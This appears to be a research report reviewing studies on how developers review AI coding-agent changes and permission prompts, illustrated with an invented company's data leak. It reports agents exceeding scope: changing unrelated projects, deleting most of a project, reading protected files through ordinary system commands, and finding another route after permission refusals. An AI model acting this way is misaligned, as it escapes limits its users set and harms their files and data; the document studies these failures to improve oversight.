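Even the developers who wanted to read everything found it hard to keep up. When a reviewer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the reviewer has to read the whole change again. Several developers also said they understood code less well when they had not written it. One spent quite some time finding out how the code worked just to change a font size.

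Developers coped by using four shortcuts. All four would probably have let the revised A through:

| Shortcut | What it relies on | What a reviewer of the revised A would find |
|---|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent keeps to the plan | The plan is to add detail behind the totals, and the agent does so |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests cover what matters | The totals still match the ledger |
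| Skim for anything odd | Faults stand out | A few lines write finance data to a folder that finance already uses |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent knows the subject better | A reviewer from another team may not know what the account rows contain |

Dhanorkar and colleagues think people will always need some shortcuts, because agents produce more than anyone can follow in full. One developer argued that if people took complete responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This argument is fair where a specification can state everything the code must do, but weaker for component A, which had no test for what its file must not contain.

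The last shortcut is particularly relevant to shared components. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". People who adopt another team's component are often in a similar position, because they want it partly for the reason that they don't know how to write it themselves.

Seventeen interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. The participants also worked mostly at well-funded companies and chose tasks that suited close review. People with less experience or time may well review less thoroughly.

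### What people do when an agent asks permission

The interviewed developers mostly checked work after the agent had finished. An agent may also stop mid-task to ask permission to run a command or change a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a survey of 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 were asked about permissions.

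About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. Some looked only at certain details, such as the name of the file (32%) or the command (25%). These answers overlap because people behave differently on different occasions. Asked separately, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. The 70% and 48% figures are hard to reconcile unless many people count a quick look at the right requests as close attention.

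Reviewers have limited attention, so it makes sense to check some requests more carefully than others. About 77% said they did so when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected, both of which are sensible reasons to take more care.

But this rule is better at preventing damage to files than disclosure of information. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant an agent read-only access, and the leak in the invented company began when component A read the customer accounts. Many respondents (62%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but they can apply that limit only if they can tell from the request that the data is sensitive. They can't tell this from a request to run the usual invoice script.

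Familiarity also made people less careful. A third of respondents admitted this, and the true share may be higher, because people often don't notice their own habits. One interviewee said he could not possibly go through all the requests. Another said that with a deadline three hours away, he would test the result and ship it if it worked, without reading anything.

The paper also cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This could mean that users click carelessly, or that they read carefully and about 93% of the requests are harmless. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the approved requests a careful person would have refused. The researchers draw one useful conclusion from their interviews: software should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, since someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry.

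Refusing a request can also be less effective than it seems. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was looking for a bug in a program. The agent eventually stopped asking and took another approach, and he could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. It may have been acceptable, but a yes-or-no prompt doesn't let people specify what they are refusing. Someone who refuses a request to read a password file may mean "don't read that file" or "don't do anything that needs the password".

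Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, but it changed others too. It had permission to change all those files, so a log of permission violations would have been empty. The support team's approval of B had the same problem, because B was allowed to post whatever was in the folder.

When asked what they would like to have, 58% of respondents chose lasting records or audit logs, and 56% chose finer control over what an agent may use. However, 42% said they sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, tiredness or too much information. People seem to want records they can check when something goes wrong, which is reasonable but different from watching the agent. The respondents came from professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented.

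### When approval did not prevent damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm. Many of the reports came from GitHub, and others from social media, product forums and blogs.

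The researchers looked for causes in the model, the harness around it and the user's review. A report could have several causes. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and user review to 105.

Of those 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval, usually because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. A prompt might show a long chain of commands that few people could interpret at a glance, or a short command like "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

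People often switched off protection as a reasonable response to a nuisance. One person disabled deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In other cases, the protection covered only the built-in file tools, as in Deep Agents, so the agent could still read a protected file with an ordinary system command.

These reports can't show how often approval fails, because they include only failures that somebody made public and leave out the many times a person refused a dangerous command. Visible damage is also more likely to be reported. Where the reports made it possible to tell, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, which is plausible for an erased folder. People would be much less likely to notice a leak like the one in the invented company, where every file was still in place.

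The reports do show that the prompt often gives the command when the user needs to know which files the command will read or change. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that bases review on the files instead. It holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and asks before the agent reads anything outside the agreed limits, because nobody can undo a disclosure. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

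With YoloFS, someone in finance could have seen that A had read the accounts database's files (if they were on the same machine) and that the file of totals had grown. But a file system does not control what an agent posts to a website, so B would have needed a separate check.

### Who bears the cost, and what reviewers want to see

An agent reduces the work of writing a change, but not necessarily the work of reviewing it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about this and published the results in two papers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers workload and fairness, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers trust and evidence. The respondents appear to be the same people, so the two papers should count as one survey.

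Among respondents, 78% had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Some resented how the work was now divided, and one objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work "reviewability debt". The change looks finished, but the reviewer has to work out what it is for, whether anyone has tested it properly, and who will maintain it.

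Respondents also answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. The first row below is about refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to accept a refactoring that passes its tests, without further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Satisfied mainly by their own reasoning through critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
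| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The gap in the first row is probably somewhat larger than the actual effect of authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second and referred specifically to explanation by a human, so the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit.

Most respondents did not want to ban AI-written changes. Before starting a review, 67% wanted the automated tests to pass and 57% wanted a clear description of what the change was meant to do. About 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting a review off was a vague, generic description that an AI appeared to have written (65%).

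Some also wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database migration, and some wanted sensitive changes to go to a person responsible for the affected area. For the revised A, that would have been the person responsible for the customer accounts.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers apply these stricter standards. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a code revision as human or AI had no clear effect on whether people accepted it, but greater complexity led them to accept more incorrect revisions. In an experiment with 28 participants, telling people that a language model had written the code led them to check it more in some ways. In the GitHub counts, people took part equally often in reviewing both kinds of pull request, but the counts don't measure how carefully they reviewed them.

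The researchers also recruited many of the survey's respondents from public projects, some of them specifically because they had posted review comments. They were probably less likely to ask people who merge changes without commenting, who may account for a good part of the 84%. The answers therefore describe what engaged reviewers think a good review requires, which is useful for designing an approval process but less useful for understanding the average approval.

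### From a code change to a shared component

All these studies concern changes to code or requests from a running agent. None of them covers people approving components for a company's registry, so this report has to rely on evidence about code review, which applies only partly to those approvals.

In both code review and component review, somebody compares a new version with an old one, reads a description that an agent may have written, and decides whether the tests are good enough. The shortcuts that developers take when reviewing code will very likely turn up in component review too. People may be even more tempted to skim a skill, because much of it is ordinary prose and no test fails when an instruction is unwise.

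A pull request changes one project, so its reviewer can search that project for everything that uses the altered code and run all the project's tests with the change in place. Someone approving a component for a registry can't do these checks for the component's future users.

Mistakes in review also affect different people. Maintainers who merge a bad change usually have to repair it themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful. But if the finance team approves a faulty component, the support team may be the first to run into the problem, as happened with the account rows.

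Shared components can also make later permission prompts less informative. An agent working from scratch may ask separately to query the accounts, write a file and post it. Once those steps are in a saved script, it may ask only to run the script, which is the "setup.py" problem again. The person at the prompt will probably assume that whoever approved the component already checked the details, though that approval may have been for another purpose or an earlier version.

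Some differences help the company. It can require a recorded approval for every component, which many open-source projects do not require for code, and a short skill takes less time to read than a large pull request. It can also hold a second review when another team adopts the component. The second reviewer could judge the component against a specific use, much as the reviewer of a pull request does. In the invented company, the time for this review was when the support team set B to read from the finance team's folder. Nobody there would have seen a pull request, because neither team had changed the other's files.
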